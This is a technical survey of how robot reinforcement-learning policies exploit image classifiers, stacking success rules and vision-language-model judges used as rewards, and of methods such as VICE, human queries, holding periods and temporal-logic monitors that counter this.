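Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the basic recipe. A person collects images and labels each one a success or a failure. Training then fits a classifier that estimates the probability $p(y=1 \mid s)$ that an image $s$ shows the finished task, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward

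$$r(s) = \log p(y=1 \mid s).$$

Because of the logarithm, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much reward (about 2.3) as a rise from 0.1 to 1. This helps a robot that is far from the goal, as long as the score rises on the way there. It also means tiny differences between the scores of failed attempts can steer training.

Images can capture goals that simpler measurements miss. In one comparison, the task was to drape a cloth over a box, but Singh and colleagues rewarded the robot arm only for moving its gripper to the right position. The gripper got there, but the cloth wasn't draped.

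Pictures of success are easy to collect because a person can arrange the finished scene and photograph it. Pictures of failure are harder to collect because failures can look like almost anything. They often come from a policy that moves at random, which rarely produces the near misses and odd poses that a trained policy does.

Training the classifier constrains its scores only on images like those in the training set. As the policy changes, the camera records new arrangements of the arm and objects. Most of these images get low scores, but a few get high scores because they share an incidental feature with the success images. The policy then learns to produce more of those images. Singh and colleagues write that only failure examples covering the whole range of possible states would prevent this.

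Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe robot policies that exploited a reward model trained on images. The model predicted a graded reward rather than a probability of success, but policies can exploit both in the same way. Its training images came from policies at every stage of learning, from random movement to mastery, so they included plenty of failures. In simulation, an arm that was supposed to lift a banana-shaped object dropped it and moved the gripper out of view, and the predicted reward stayed high. Another arm, which was supposed to stack two cubes, blocked the camera's view of all the objects. Neither pose would be likely to fool a person, unlike the hand that hovered in front of an object in OpenAI's experiment. Xu and Denil show a few frames of each case and don't report how often either occurred.

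### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster. At first, it pushes the mug properly in 10% of episodes, and 30% of those pushes succeed. The classifier accepts all of these successes. In 0.1% of episodes, the arm happens to hide the coaster, and the classifier wrongly accepts all of these too. It rejects all other episodes. In this very simplified model of learning, each round multiplies each behaviour's share of episodes by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

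| Rounds of training | Episodes that hide the coaster | Episodes accepted | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 32% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 2% |

Before the policy is trained, the classifier judges 99.9% of episodes correctly, and a test on 500 of them would probably contain no example of its mistake. After six rounds, nearly all the policy's reward comes from that mistake. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a researcher who tracked only that number would think the policy was steadily improving.

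The robot learns to exploit the false positive in this example because hiding the coaster works every time, while pushing works only 30% of the time. If the robot quickly learned to push reliably, the two behaviours would earn the same reward and hiding the coaster would stay rare. Whether a robot learns to exploit a classifier's error therefore depends partly on how hard the real task is.

### The policy's own images as failures

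*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposes updating the classifier as the policy changes. The method, VICE, repeatedly runs the policy, trains the classifier to separate the person's success examples from the states the policy has just visited, and updates the policy with the new reward. In the mug example, pictures of the hidden coaster would soon fill the set of failures. Since no success picture looks like them, the classifier would score them lower, and the policy would have to find another way to earn reward.

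The classifier in VICE has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the learned part and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $\log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term pays the policy for keeping its actions varied. Including $\pi$ in the classifier is also meant to stop an action from losing its score merely because the policy has begun to take it often. The correction covers actions but not the states that the policy reaches, a gap that Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

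"Variational Inverse Control with Events" compared its method, VICE, with a fixed classifier trained on success states and an equal number of states from a random policy. In a simulated pushing task with camera images, the object ended up an average of 0.25 from its goal with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. A four-legged robot that started 3 m from its goal finished 2.71 m away with the fixed classifier and 0.64 m away with VICE. In a variant that rewarded reaching the goal at least once, the robot trained with the fixed classifier finished 3.93 m away, farther than it had started.

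These results don't show how much of the difference came from exploitation. Fu and colleagues also trained policies on the true signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. That signal has no false positives, yet those policies finished 0.17 and 1.61 from the goal, worse than with VICE. Some of VICE's advantage must therefore come from a reward that gives more guidance before the policy reaches the goal, and the fixed classifier may have failed partly because it gave too little. VICE also needed many examples of success states, 500 for the four-legged robot and 10,000 for pushing.

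### When a success counts as a failure

Labeling everything the policy does as a failure is reasonable while the policy performs badly. Once the policy starts to succeed, the classifier is trained on images of finished tasks that are labeled as successes in one set and failures in the other. It can only tell the two sets apart by irrelevant features, such as the lighting or a detail of one recording. The score for a real success then falls, and a policy that has learned the task can lose its reward for doing it.

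Xu and Denil measured this in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method that also trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from the policy's behaviour. As a simulated arm learned to lift an object, the classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it was trained on but accepted fewer and fewer held-out ones, because it had memorized particular recordings instead of learning what success looks like.

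Their remedy treats the policy's images as unlabelled, a mixture of successes and failures in unknown order. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in that mixture. Let $a_U$ be the share of the policy's images that the classifier accepts, $a_P$ the share of known successes it accepts, and $a_F$ the share of failures it accepts. Then

$$a_U = \eta\, a_P + (1-\eta)\, a_F, \quad \text{so} \quad (1-\eta)\, a_F = a_U - \eta\, a_P.$$

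The left-hand side is the false positives that training should reduce. The right-hand side can be computed without labelling any failures. In practice, Xu and Denil replace these shares with a smooth loss and stop the estimate from falling far below zero, since a true error rate cannot be negative.

If half of the policy's images show successes and $\eta = 0.5$, a perfect classifier has $a_U = 0.5$ and $a_P = 1$, so the penalty is zero. If all the policy's images had been labeled "failure", the same classifier would have appeared wrong about half of them. With the new loss, the classifier in the lifting task accepted all the demonstrations, including the held-out ones, and still rejected nearly all the known failures.

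Xu and Denil also applied the idea to exploited reward models. A second classifier estimates whether an image resembles the reward model's training data, and the policy gets no reward for images classified as dissimilar. In the lifting example, this removed the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. The policies did about as well as ones trained on the true reward. Another baseline used the lowest prediction from several reward models, but in a simulated walking task its policy improved and then got worse because none of the models was reliable on the new images.

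The weak point is $\eta$, which should rise as the policy improves but which Xu and Denil kept at 0.5. If only 10% of the policy's images show successes, the estimate for a perfect classifier is $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$, so the classifier could also accept failures amounting to another 40% of the images before the estimate rose above zero. If 90% show successes, a perfect classifier incurs a penalty of 0.4, and training pushes it to reject some successes. Consistent with this, the classifier in the experiments rejected nearly everything when $\eta$ was too low and accepted nearly everything when it was too high. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which uses the same correction, also fixed $\eta$ at 0.5.

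### Asking a person during training

Singh and colleagues got some of the missing labels from a person. At regular intervals, their system shows the person the image that the classifier has scored highest since the last query and asks whether the task is finished. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain worked less well. Singh and colleagues explain that a false positive must have a high score, so the highest-scoring images are the best ones to check.

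The experiments tested this method on a real robot arm, which pushed a mug onto a coaster, draped a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. Training for each task began with 80 images of success and took 90 minutes to four hours. During that time, a person answered 25 to 75 queries, about one for every 250 to 500 steps. The success rates come from 10 trials per task.

| Reward | Pushing | Draping | Bookshelf |
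|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Queries | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE with queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the combined method, only a "yes" answer changes the data, because the policy's images already count as failures. The queries therefore help by adding examples of success that the original 80 pictures didn't cover, while VICE handles the false positives. That probably explains why the combination did so much better than either method alone.

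The zeros in the first row may reflect exploitation of the classifier, but Singh and colleagues don't report what those policies did or how often the classifier accepted their failures. In their simulated door-opening task, policies trained with a fixed classifier failed in almost every run, and so did policies trained on the simulator's true success signal. At least in that task, a lack of guidance would have been enough to cause failure even without exploitation.

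*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) uses richer feedback. A person scrubs through the video of an episode and draws a curve of how close the robot is to finishing, with a zone at the top for success. People agreed on which moments were better but not on the scale, so the reward model doesn't have to reproduce the curve. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, training pushes the model to score the first at least 0.1 higher. Training also pushes the model to score frames in the success zone at least 0.9 and all others at most 0.7.

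The policies learned from stored recordings, without moving the robot during training. Even so, Cabi and colleagues report that early policies often exploited "delusions", meaning high predicted rewards for undesired behaviour. When people saw this on the robot, they drew curves for some of the affected episodes and trained a new reward model, then a new policy. Two or three rounds were usually enough. For the task of stacking a green object on a red one, people eventually drew curves for 1,201 episodes, and a human operator judged that the final policy succeeded in 60% of trials with familiar objects. Cabi and colleagues don't describe or count the delusions, but exploitation seems to have been routine enough that they made repairing it part of their normal work.

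### Classifiers on real robots since 2024

Later systems kept the classifier simple and put more human effort into the rest of the training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which learned to install computer parts, assemble an IKEA shelf and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. For each task, an operator steers the robot by hand for about five minutes to collect some 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. If the classifier accepts failures or rejects successes, the operator collects more images of those cases. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements.

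Luo and colleagues report that the classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on test images, but this still leaves room for false acceptances. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, a classifier that rejected everything would be 83% accurate, and one with 95% accuracy could be accepting up to 6% of failure images. A low error rate per image can also add up over an episode. If a classifier wrongly accepts one failure image in 1,000 and the errors are independent, about 10% of failed episodes with 100 images will contain an accepted one. Errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real share would be lower, but a robot that holds a wrongly accepted pose could then pass repeatedly.

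A stricter threshold, such as the 0.85 in *PAKT*, reduces false positives but misses some successes. It doesn't help against an image that the classifier accepts with high confidence.

HIL-SERL's policies nevertheless succeeded in all 100 trials of nearly every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. The strongest evidence that these successes were real is a test that didn't use an image classifier: a computer booted after the robot had installed its memory, drive and cable.

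Human guidance probably helped to prevent exploitation, although Luo and colleagues introduced it mainly to speed up learning. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and an operator takes over whenever the policy gets stuck, often at first and hardly at all by the end. The policy therefore learns early to earn the reward by completing the task, so it has less to gain from a false positive. Without demonstrations or corrections, it failed every trial on the three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of trials at inserting a memory module, 0% at fitting a car dashboard and 100% at flipping an object in a pan.

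*ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up to improve a policy already trained on general robot data. After 15 to 90 minutes of further training per task, the policy succeeded in an average of 96.3% of trials across eight tasks, including putting bread in a toaster and hanging a decorative knot. Part of the training objective still rewards imitating the demonstrations, which should make strange poses less likely.

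Chen and colleagues warn that the policy could settle on a gripper position that triggers a false positive, though they present this as a risk and not as something they observed. Their reward would favour such a shortcut if it were quick. The robot receives 10 for success and loses 0.05 at each step, so a real success after 30 steps earns 8.5 and a false one after 10 steps earns 9.5.

A person is still present for most of this training. In six of the eight *ConRFT* tasks, someone put the objects back by hand after each attempt, and a 45- to 60-minute session produced only about 80 to 120 attempts. At that pace, an operator would probably notice a robot that kept earning reward with its gripper in an odd place. But the published results for HIL-SERL and *ConRFT* don't include the share of failed attempts that the classifiers accepted before and after training. Wan and colleagues propose measuring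 exploitation by rescoring rollouts from each stage of training with judges that the policy has never trained on. A person could rescore all of the roughly 100 attempts in a session.

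## Why an unstable stack can pass a check at one instant

Simulators avoid many of the problems of image classifiers, but a simulator's rule can still accept a stack that is about to fall. Over the years, researchers have added clauses to stacking rules, each of which removes a particular false success.

### How the rules grew

The simplest rule uses only position. In *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019), a block counts as correctly placed if it is within a tolerance of its target. The rule ignores the gripper and the block's speed, so a block can pass while the robot is still holding it or while falling through the target position.

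Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, introduced RGB-Stacking, a DeepMind benchmark in which a robot puts a red object on a blue one and ignores a green one. Many of the objects have slanted or nearly round sides, and the group found it surprisingly difficult to define a stack for all of them. In slides about the work, Lee and colleagues summarize their rule for real robots: the red centre of mass is above the blue one and the gripper is open. In full, the rule is

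$$z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{blue}} > 2.5\ \text{cm}, \qquad \text{horizontal distance} < 3\ \text{cm}, \qquad f < 30,$$

where $f$ is the gripper's position, from 0 (fully open) to 255 (closed). There is no upper limit on height because one red object is 15 cm long and can stand on end.

The gripper clause rules out a block that the robot is still holding, but the red object could still be leaning on the green one or on an open finger. In simulation, the group replaced the gripper clause with two contact clauses, which require that the red object touch the blue one and that it not touch the robot or the basket around the objects. This rules out support from the finger, though the red object may still lean partly on the green one.

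StackCube also limits speed. *ManiSkill2* describes the red cube as placed "stably", which in the current ManiSkill code means moving at no more than 0.01 m/s and turning at no more than 0.5 radians per second. This limit rejects cubes that are already falling fast. RoboVerse's documentation page *stack_cube* gives the position tolerance as half the cube's size, but the code allows half the diagonal of a face plus 5 mm, or about 40 mm for two 5 cm cubes. If the cubes' sides are parallel, the upper cube's centre passes the supporting edge at 25 mm, so the position check can accept a cube whose centre is unsupported.

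Half the diagonal is a reasonable limit when a corner of the lower cube points towards the overhang, but the code applies it in every direction. In StackCube, the speed limit alone therefore has to exclude many cubes that can't stay up. *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) still evaluates its policies with this rule. *SkillS* (2022) has a similar gap, with a horizontal tolerance of 3 cm for cubes about 4 cm wide, whose edge is only about 2 cm from the centre.

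*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these clauses in a benchmark of 48 simulated scenes. Placement requires the right location, an open gripper, contact with the support, and speeds below 0.08 m/s and 1 rad/s. Most scenes also require objects that serve as reference points to stay within 5 cm of where they started, so the robot can't pass by pushing the base under the object.

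| Rule | Horizontal distance | Release | Contact with support | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB-Stacking, real robot | under 3 cm | gripper open | not checked | not checked |
| RGB-Stacking, simulation | up to 5 cm | no contact with robot | required | not checked |
| StackCube | up to half-diagonal + 5 mm | not grasped | height only | 0.01 m/s, 0.5 rad/s |
| ManipScope | varies by scene | gripper released | required | 0.08 m/s, 1 rad/s |

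### A falling cube that passes

A speed limit doesn't exclude every falling cube. Suppose a robot releases a level, stationary cube with sides of $a = 5$ cm when its centre is $d = 1$ mm beyond the supporting edge. Assume that the cube pivots about that edge without slipping and that its tilt $\theta$, in radians, is small.

Gravity pulls on the centre of the cube, which is a horizontal distance of about $d + a\theta/2$ from the edge, so the torque is $mg(d + a\theta/2)$. The cube's moment of inertia about the edge is about $\tfrac{5}{12}ma^2$. Dividing the torque by the moment of inertia gives

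$$\ddot\theta = k^2\left(\theta + \frac{2d}{a}\right), \qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{6g}{5a}} \approx 15.3\ \text{per second},$$

and for a cube that starts level and at rest the solution is

$$\theta(t) = \frac{2d}{a}\,(\cosh kt - 1).$$

| Time since release | Tilt | Angular speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.7° | 0.5 rad/s |
| 0.10 s | 3.3° | 1.4 rad/s |
| 0.15 s | 9.3° | 3.0 rad/s |

The cube takes about 0.15 s to tilt by 10° and rotates at less than 1 rad/s for about 0.08 s. A check that runs 20 times a second, or every 0.05 s, takes at least one reading during those 0.08 s. It would accept the cube if it used ManipScope's speed limits and its location clause tolerated the 26 mm offset.

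StackCube's limits are stricter, but the cube's centre still takes about 0.04 s to reach the 0.01 m/s limit. A 20 Hz check would therefore accept the cube about four times in five if the release came at a random moment between readings. Tightening the limits further would shorten this time but not eliminate it, because the cube starts from rest. Very low limits would also reject good stacks because, according to a comment in the ManiSkill code, simulation on a graphics processor can report a rather high angular velocity for a cube that isn't really rotating.

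The RGB-Stacking rule for real robots would probably reject this cube, even though the rule doesn't limit the cube's speed. The gripper opens to 85 mm at a nominal top speed of 150 mm/s, so its fingers need very roughly 0.2 s to go from the cube's width to the required opening. By then the cube's centre has moved outside the 3 cm limit. The requirement that the gripper be open therefore acts as a short waiting period, although it was meant to detect release.

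The simulation rule has no such delay. A tipping cube still touches the one below, doesn't touch the robot, and stays within 5 cm of it horizontally for most of its fall. The rule would count the cube as stacked during nearly all of that time, so the result depends on when the benchmark applies the rule.

### When the reading counts

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) formally defines success as a function of the whole sequence of states and actions. Stacking benchmarks usually reduce that sequence to one measurement, and the choice of measurement determines what a policy can ignore and still pass.

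| When the episode counts as a success | What a policy can ignore |
|---|---|
| The check accepts the last step | Everything before that step, and a collapse after the deadline |
| The check accepts any step, and the episode continues | Everything before and after the accepted step |
| The check accepts a step, and the episode ends there | The same, and training never includes what happens next |

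RGB-Stacking judges success at the last step of a 20-second episode, a rule Lee and colleagues chose to exclude stacks that form briefly by accident and then fall. The rule is stricter the earlier the robot finishes. A stack completed after 8 seconds has to survive for another 12, while one completed after 19.9 seconds has to survive for only 0.1. The cube in the calculation would pass the simulation rule if the robot let go of it just before the deadline. A policy would need the elapsed time as an input to exploit this reliably, and the observations in RGB-Stacking don't include a clock.

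The last-step rule also affects later training. In one of their methods for improving a policy with real-robot data, Lee and colleagues trained the policy to imitate only the episodes whose last frame showed a stack. This keeps attempts that succeeded late but discards those in which the robot built a stack and then knocked it over.

ManipScope records a success as soon as the check accepts a state. Mattes and colleagues also end the episode at that point, in both training and evaluation. Ending the episode there doesn't change whether a given rollout counts as a success, but it can change the policy that training produces. A policy can learn from a collapse only if the episode is still running and the collapse lowers its reward.

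The shaping reward in RGB-Stacking gives the policy 0.8 at each step for a stack with the gripper still beside it, and up to 1 once the gripper has moved about 10 cm above the red object. If the stack falls, the reward drops to that of an earlier stage for as long as the objects stay apart. As with the Lego bricks, a lasting stack therefore earns much more than a brief one, and here letting go also earns slightly more than holding on.

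Rewarding speed can make the problem of early stopping worse. Suppose a policy can either drop the cube, finishing after 40 steps, or lower it and let it settle, finishing after 60. A snapshot check accepts both every time and gives a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. Dropping the cube earns a discounted reward of $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$, and letting it settle earns $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. The policy should therefore drop the cube, even if every dropped cube falls off a moment later. If the check instead required the cube to stay in place for 20 more steps, and half of the dropped cubes and all of the lowered ones did, dropping would earn 0.27 and settling 0.45. A fixed penalty per step or a tight time limit would also favor finishing early.

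### The evidence from trained policies

Published cases of policies that learned to build precarious stacks are rare, and few include numbers. *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a policy that sometimes completed a six-block tower that then toppled. The paper counts these episodes as failures, so they weren't false positives. It also reports that when the next block lay close to the tower's base, the arm often moved back and forth without picking it up, possibly because picking it up risked knocking the tower down.

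Mattes and colleagues provide the closest thing to a measurement. They tested their policies in simulation against two stricter criteria without retraining. In one test, the policy kept acting and all the cubes had to stay in place for 2 seconds without interruption. In the other, a script opened and lifted the gripper once every cube was in place and nearly still, and the check took its reading 2 seconds later. The tests had different time limits, so each has its own starting figure. The results for 15 cubes were:

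| Structure | First accepted step → held for 2 s | First accepted step → standing 2 s after release |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks three cubes high | 93% → 93% | 90% → 85% |
| Stacks six cubes high | 88% → 68% | 86% → 41% |
| Wall | 97% → 83% | 92% → 79% |

The low stacks were mostly stable and the tall ones were often unstable, although 15 cubes is well beyond the number in training. The scripted release also caused some of the failures, since about 10% of episodes failed after release even with a single cube.

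The wall result is harder to explain away because five cubes is within the training range. Success fell from 98% when the wall had to pass the check at only one step to 82% when it had to stay complete for 2 seconds. The policy had 50 seconds per cube and could rebuild, yet in about 16% of episodes it completed the wall but never kept it complete for 2 seconds. The arm may have disturbed the finished wall, because training had always stopped at completion.

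These figures don't show that the policies exploited the check. Mattes and colleagues didn't train matching policies with the 2-second requirement, or report how often structures fell apart early in training. The policies may have built unstable walls because stable ones are hard to build, regardless of which check is used.

In another experiment, they trained policies to turn a pyramid of cubes into a square, counting only the finished square as success. The policies knocked the pyramid down and collected the cubes from the floor, and with six cubes they succeeded in 87% of episodes. When the group trained policies with an added rule that an episode failed if a cube dropped more than 4 cm before the gripper had held it, success with six cubes was 42%. Knocking the pyramid down is a false success only if the task forbids it, but checking only the finished square did not reward policies for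 taking the pyramid apart carefully.

### Waiting before judging

A holding period requires the stack to satisfy the rule continuously for a set time, which the toppling calculation suggests can be short. Reducing the overhang tenfold delays the fall by only about 0.15 s, so even a cube whose centre is 0.01 mm beyond the edge tilts by 10° within 0.45 s. Larger objects fall more slowly, but a 16 cm cube, the size Mattes and colleagues used in these tests, still takes only 0.4 s to tilt that far with a 1 mm overhang. One second should therefore catch almost any rigid cube of these sizes that topples over an edge. An object that slides or rolls slowly could need longer, and one of the red objects in RGB-Stacking is nearly a cylinder.

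Requiring the stack to stay up for one second adds 20 steps to every successful episode at 20 Hz and delays the reward. The check also has to require the robot to let go, since a robot can easily hold a cube still for a second. If the policy keeps acting during the wait, the arm may knock over a good stack. Counting that as a failure may be right for a robot that has to finish the job unaided, but the result then depends on both the quality of the stack and the policy's behaviour afterwards.

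Some rules include a wait without specifying a duration. *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) counts a block as stacked only after the robot has let go and returned to its starting position. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a bowl-stacking task in which both arms have to return to within 15 cm and 20° of where they began. The return gives an unstable stack time to fall, but requiring it can also reject a sound stack. In one episode, the three bowls were upright and stacked, but the attempt earned 15 points out of 100 because the arms hadn't returned.

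In simulation, the physics can also keep running without input from the policy, and the wait need not have a fixed length. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) places an object, advances the simulator until the scene stabilizes, and only then checks whether the object is still on its base and whether the base has moved too far. *Acquiring Target Stacking Skills by Goal-Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats a block as released when it touches the structure and ends the episode if the structure collapses.

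This approach requires extra computation, a definition of "stable" that tolerates simulator noise, and a time limit for scenes that never settle. If the scene includes a simulated arm, the check must also specify what the arm does while the scene settles. An arm that freezes with a finger against the cube may be holding the stack up, but using a script to withdraw it may knock the stack down, as probably happened in some of the tests by Mattes and colleagues.

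### Pushing the stack

A holding period accepts a cube that is barely stable. Suppose the cube's centre is 1 mm inside the supporting edge instead of 1 mm outside. It will stand indefinitely if nothing touches it, but a sideways push at the height of its centre tips it over if the force exceeds

$$F = \frac{2 \times 1\ \text{mm}}{50\ \text{mm}}\, mg = 0.04\,mg,$$

or 4% of its weight. A check that pushed with 10% of the cube's weight would require a margin of at least 2.5 mm. The designer has to choose the force, and that choice decides how sturdy a stack must be. If the task only asks for a stack that stands, a push test may be too strict.

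In simulation, the check could copy the scene and push the stack in the copy, leaving the original untouched. Mattes and colleagues already copied running simulations to compare what happened with parts of their policy switched off. On a real robot, a push takes time and can knock over a good stack.

In *Precise Object Placement Using Force-Torque Feedback*, Lerner, Tam and Equi (2024) tried a gentler physical test before releasing the object. Their robot pressed it down on a stack and measured the forces and torques at the robot's wrist, since off-centre contact produces a torque. Each measurement took 0.6 seconds after the arm stopped. The robot recognized a stable position in all 16 trials where the first position was stable, but only 17% of the trials that needed adjustment succeeded. Lerner and colleagues suspect that the method couldn't distinguish stable positions from nearly stable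 ones. That is plausible, since pressing with 10 newtons 1 mm off centre produces a torque of only 0.01 newton-metres. They suggest letting go slowly and observing how the object begins to move.

### Writing time into the rule

Temporal logic makes it possible to state such requirements precisely. SPECOLA, the tool that Mensah and Kress-Gazit built, uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. A holding period becomes

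$$\texttt{historically[0,1s](goal)},$$

which is true when the goal has held at every step of the past second. The language can also express order. For the cubes, one could write

$$(\text{on top} \wedge \neg\,\text{grasped})\ \mathbf{S}_{[1\,\text{s},\,20\,\text{s}]}\ \text{grasped},$$

where $\mathbf{S}$ means "since". The formula is true if the robot was grasping the cube at some moment between 1 and 20 seconds ago and, at every step since then, the cube has been free and on top. It excludes the cube that is still in the gripper and the one that has only just left it.

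The tool also computes a robustness score, which is positive when a condition holds and negative when it doesn't. The size of the score shows how far the condition is from the boundary between holding and failing. For a condition that must hold over a period, the score is the lowest value in that period, so a failure at any moment makes it negative. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit applied the one-second rule to 47 rollouts that a benchmark had counted as successes, only 16 passed.

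A temporal rule's reliability depends on the conditions it checks. If the position clause used the true supporting edge, at 25 mm, the overhanging cube in the calculation would score −1 mm before it began to tip, but with StackCube's limit of about 40 mm it would score +14 mm. The one-second requirement would still detect the fall through the speed clause, but the position score would not indicate beforehand that the cube was going to fall.

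Running the monitor lengthened the control loop by an average of 17.6% in Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tests. Extracting the simulator's state took most of the added time, at 3.3 milliseconds per step, while evaluating the formulas took about 0.5 milliseconds. Their policies were large models that needed nearly 16 milliseconds per step, so the same overhead would take up a larger share of training time in reinforcement learning with a small, fast policy. SPECOLA also depends on exact simulator state, sampled once per action. On a physical robot, the monitor would have to handle sensor readings that arrive at different times and with different delays.

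## Vision-language models as judges of success

A laboratory that uses a vision-language model (VLM) to judge success can switch tasks by changing the instruction, without writing a new rule or training a new classifier. By late 2026, the best VLMs correctly judged more than 90% of attempts by a familiar type of robot. But even a model built for robotics has given a perfect score to a robot that was still holding a toy in the air, and a policy trained on such judgments can learn to fail in the ways the model accepts.

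### Similarity scores and direct questions

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as question answering. The model receives images of an attempt and a question about whether the robot did the task, and its answer determines whether the attempt counts as a success. As Chen notes, they also measured how well this worked for instructions and environments that were new to the model.

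Rocamonde and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, did without the question. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a sentence into two vectors, $e_I$ and $e_T$. Training pulls the vectors of a picture and its caption together. The reward is the similarity between the camera image and a description of the goal:

$$r = \frac{e_I \cdot e_T}{\lVert e_I\rVert\,\lVert e_T\rVert}.$$

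Rewarding a robot at each step by the similarity between a camera image and a caption describing the goal requires no labels and no further training. However, this similarity measures how well the caption fits the image, which is a looser test than whether the task is done. An image of a red cube beside a green cube already matches most of the caption "a red cube on a green cube". Suppose the similarity is 0.27 before the robot moves and 0.29 once the stack is finished. Over 50 steps, an arm that does nothing collects a total reward of 13.5, and one that completes the stack halfway through collects 14.0. If an odd gripper pose raised the similarity to 0.30, an arm that held that pose throughout would collect 15. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such scores often need normalization or a threshold before a robot can learn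 from them.

RoboCLIP (Sontakke and colleagues, 2023) scores a whole video of the robot's attempt. A frozen model encodes the video as one vector, and the reward is the dot product of that vector with the vector for a text instruction or a demonstration video. The robot receives this reward once, at the end of the episode, so it can't accumulate reward by staying in a high-scoring state. But the score measures resemblance, and a failed attempt can resemble a successful one for most of its length. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with several kinds of VLM reward on four simulated MetaWorld tasks. The policies trained on RoboCLIP's score solved none of the tasks, while those trained on a VLM's direct yes-or-no verdict solved some.

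### What the judges got wrong

Early work usually tested one model on one robot. *RoboReward* compared 22 VLMs on 2,831 recorded attempts by 14 types of real robot. Each model received the instruction and video for an attempt and rated the final result from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). A person had checked the reference score for every attempt.

Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the group had to manufacture failures. One method was to keep the video and change the instruction, so that a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. They added human-scored attempts from RoboArena, a collection of policy tests that contains real failures, and trained two models of their own on 45,072 examples. When they left out the manufactured failures,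 the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points, although its error on RoboArena hardly changed. The real failures came from one type of robot, and training on them did little to help the model judge failures elsewhere.

The larger model had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69, GPT-5 at 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, at 0.91. Errors varied widely across the source datasets. GPT-5, for example, was off by 0.28 points on one and 1.37 on another.

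They also don't show whether a model is too generous or too strict. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was both across three attempts by a real arm that *RoboReward* describes. In the first, the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot opened the drawer but got only 2. In the third, the robot was told to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. The model again gave a 5, although the last frame showed the gripper still holding the monkey above the towel.

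The group then prompted the model to describe the same videos. The model identified the drawer, the handle and even the label on a can in the background, but got the events wrong. It described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling in the video of the closed drawer, and said the toy monkey ended up on the cloth. The group attributes these errors to the model filling gaps in the evidence with what usually happens in such a task. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* that this may be because robot videos on the internet mostly show robots succeeding. If that is right, a policy could earn reward by performing the familiar beginning of a task and leaving out the end.

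*RoboReward* also used the models' scores to train a real robot on these two tasks. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |
| *RoboReward*'s larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With Gemini's scores, the robot went from one success with the monkey to two. The policy may have learned to carry the monkey to the towel and keep hold of it, but the scores may also have limited its improvement by undervaluing its successes. The success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

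### Accuracy in 2026

The newest judge with detailed results is RoboJev, which Chen released in October 2026. It is an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, trained on 52,598 robot episodes. Instead of asking it to write an answer, Chen reads off its internal scores for the words "true" and "false", $z_1$ and $z_0$, and converts them to a probability of success. Apart from two tiny corrections, the formula is

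$$p = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T}}, \qquad T = 0.9.$$

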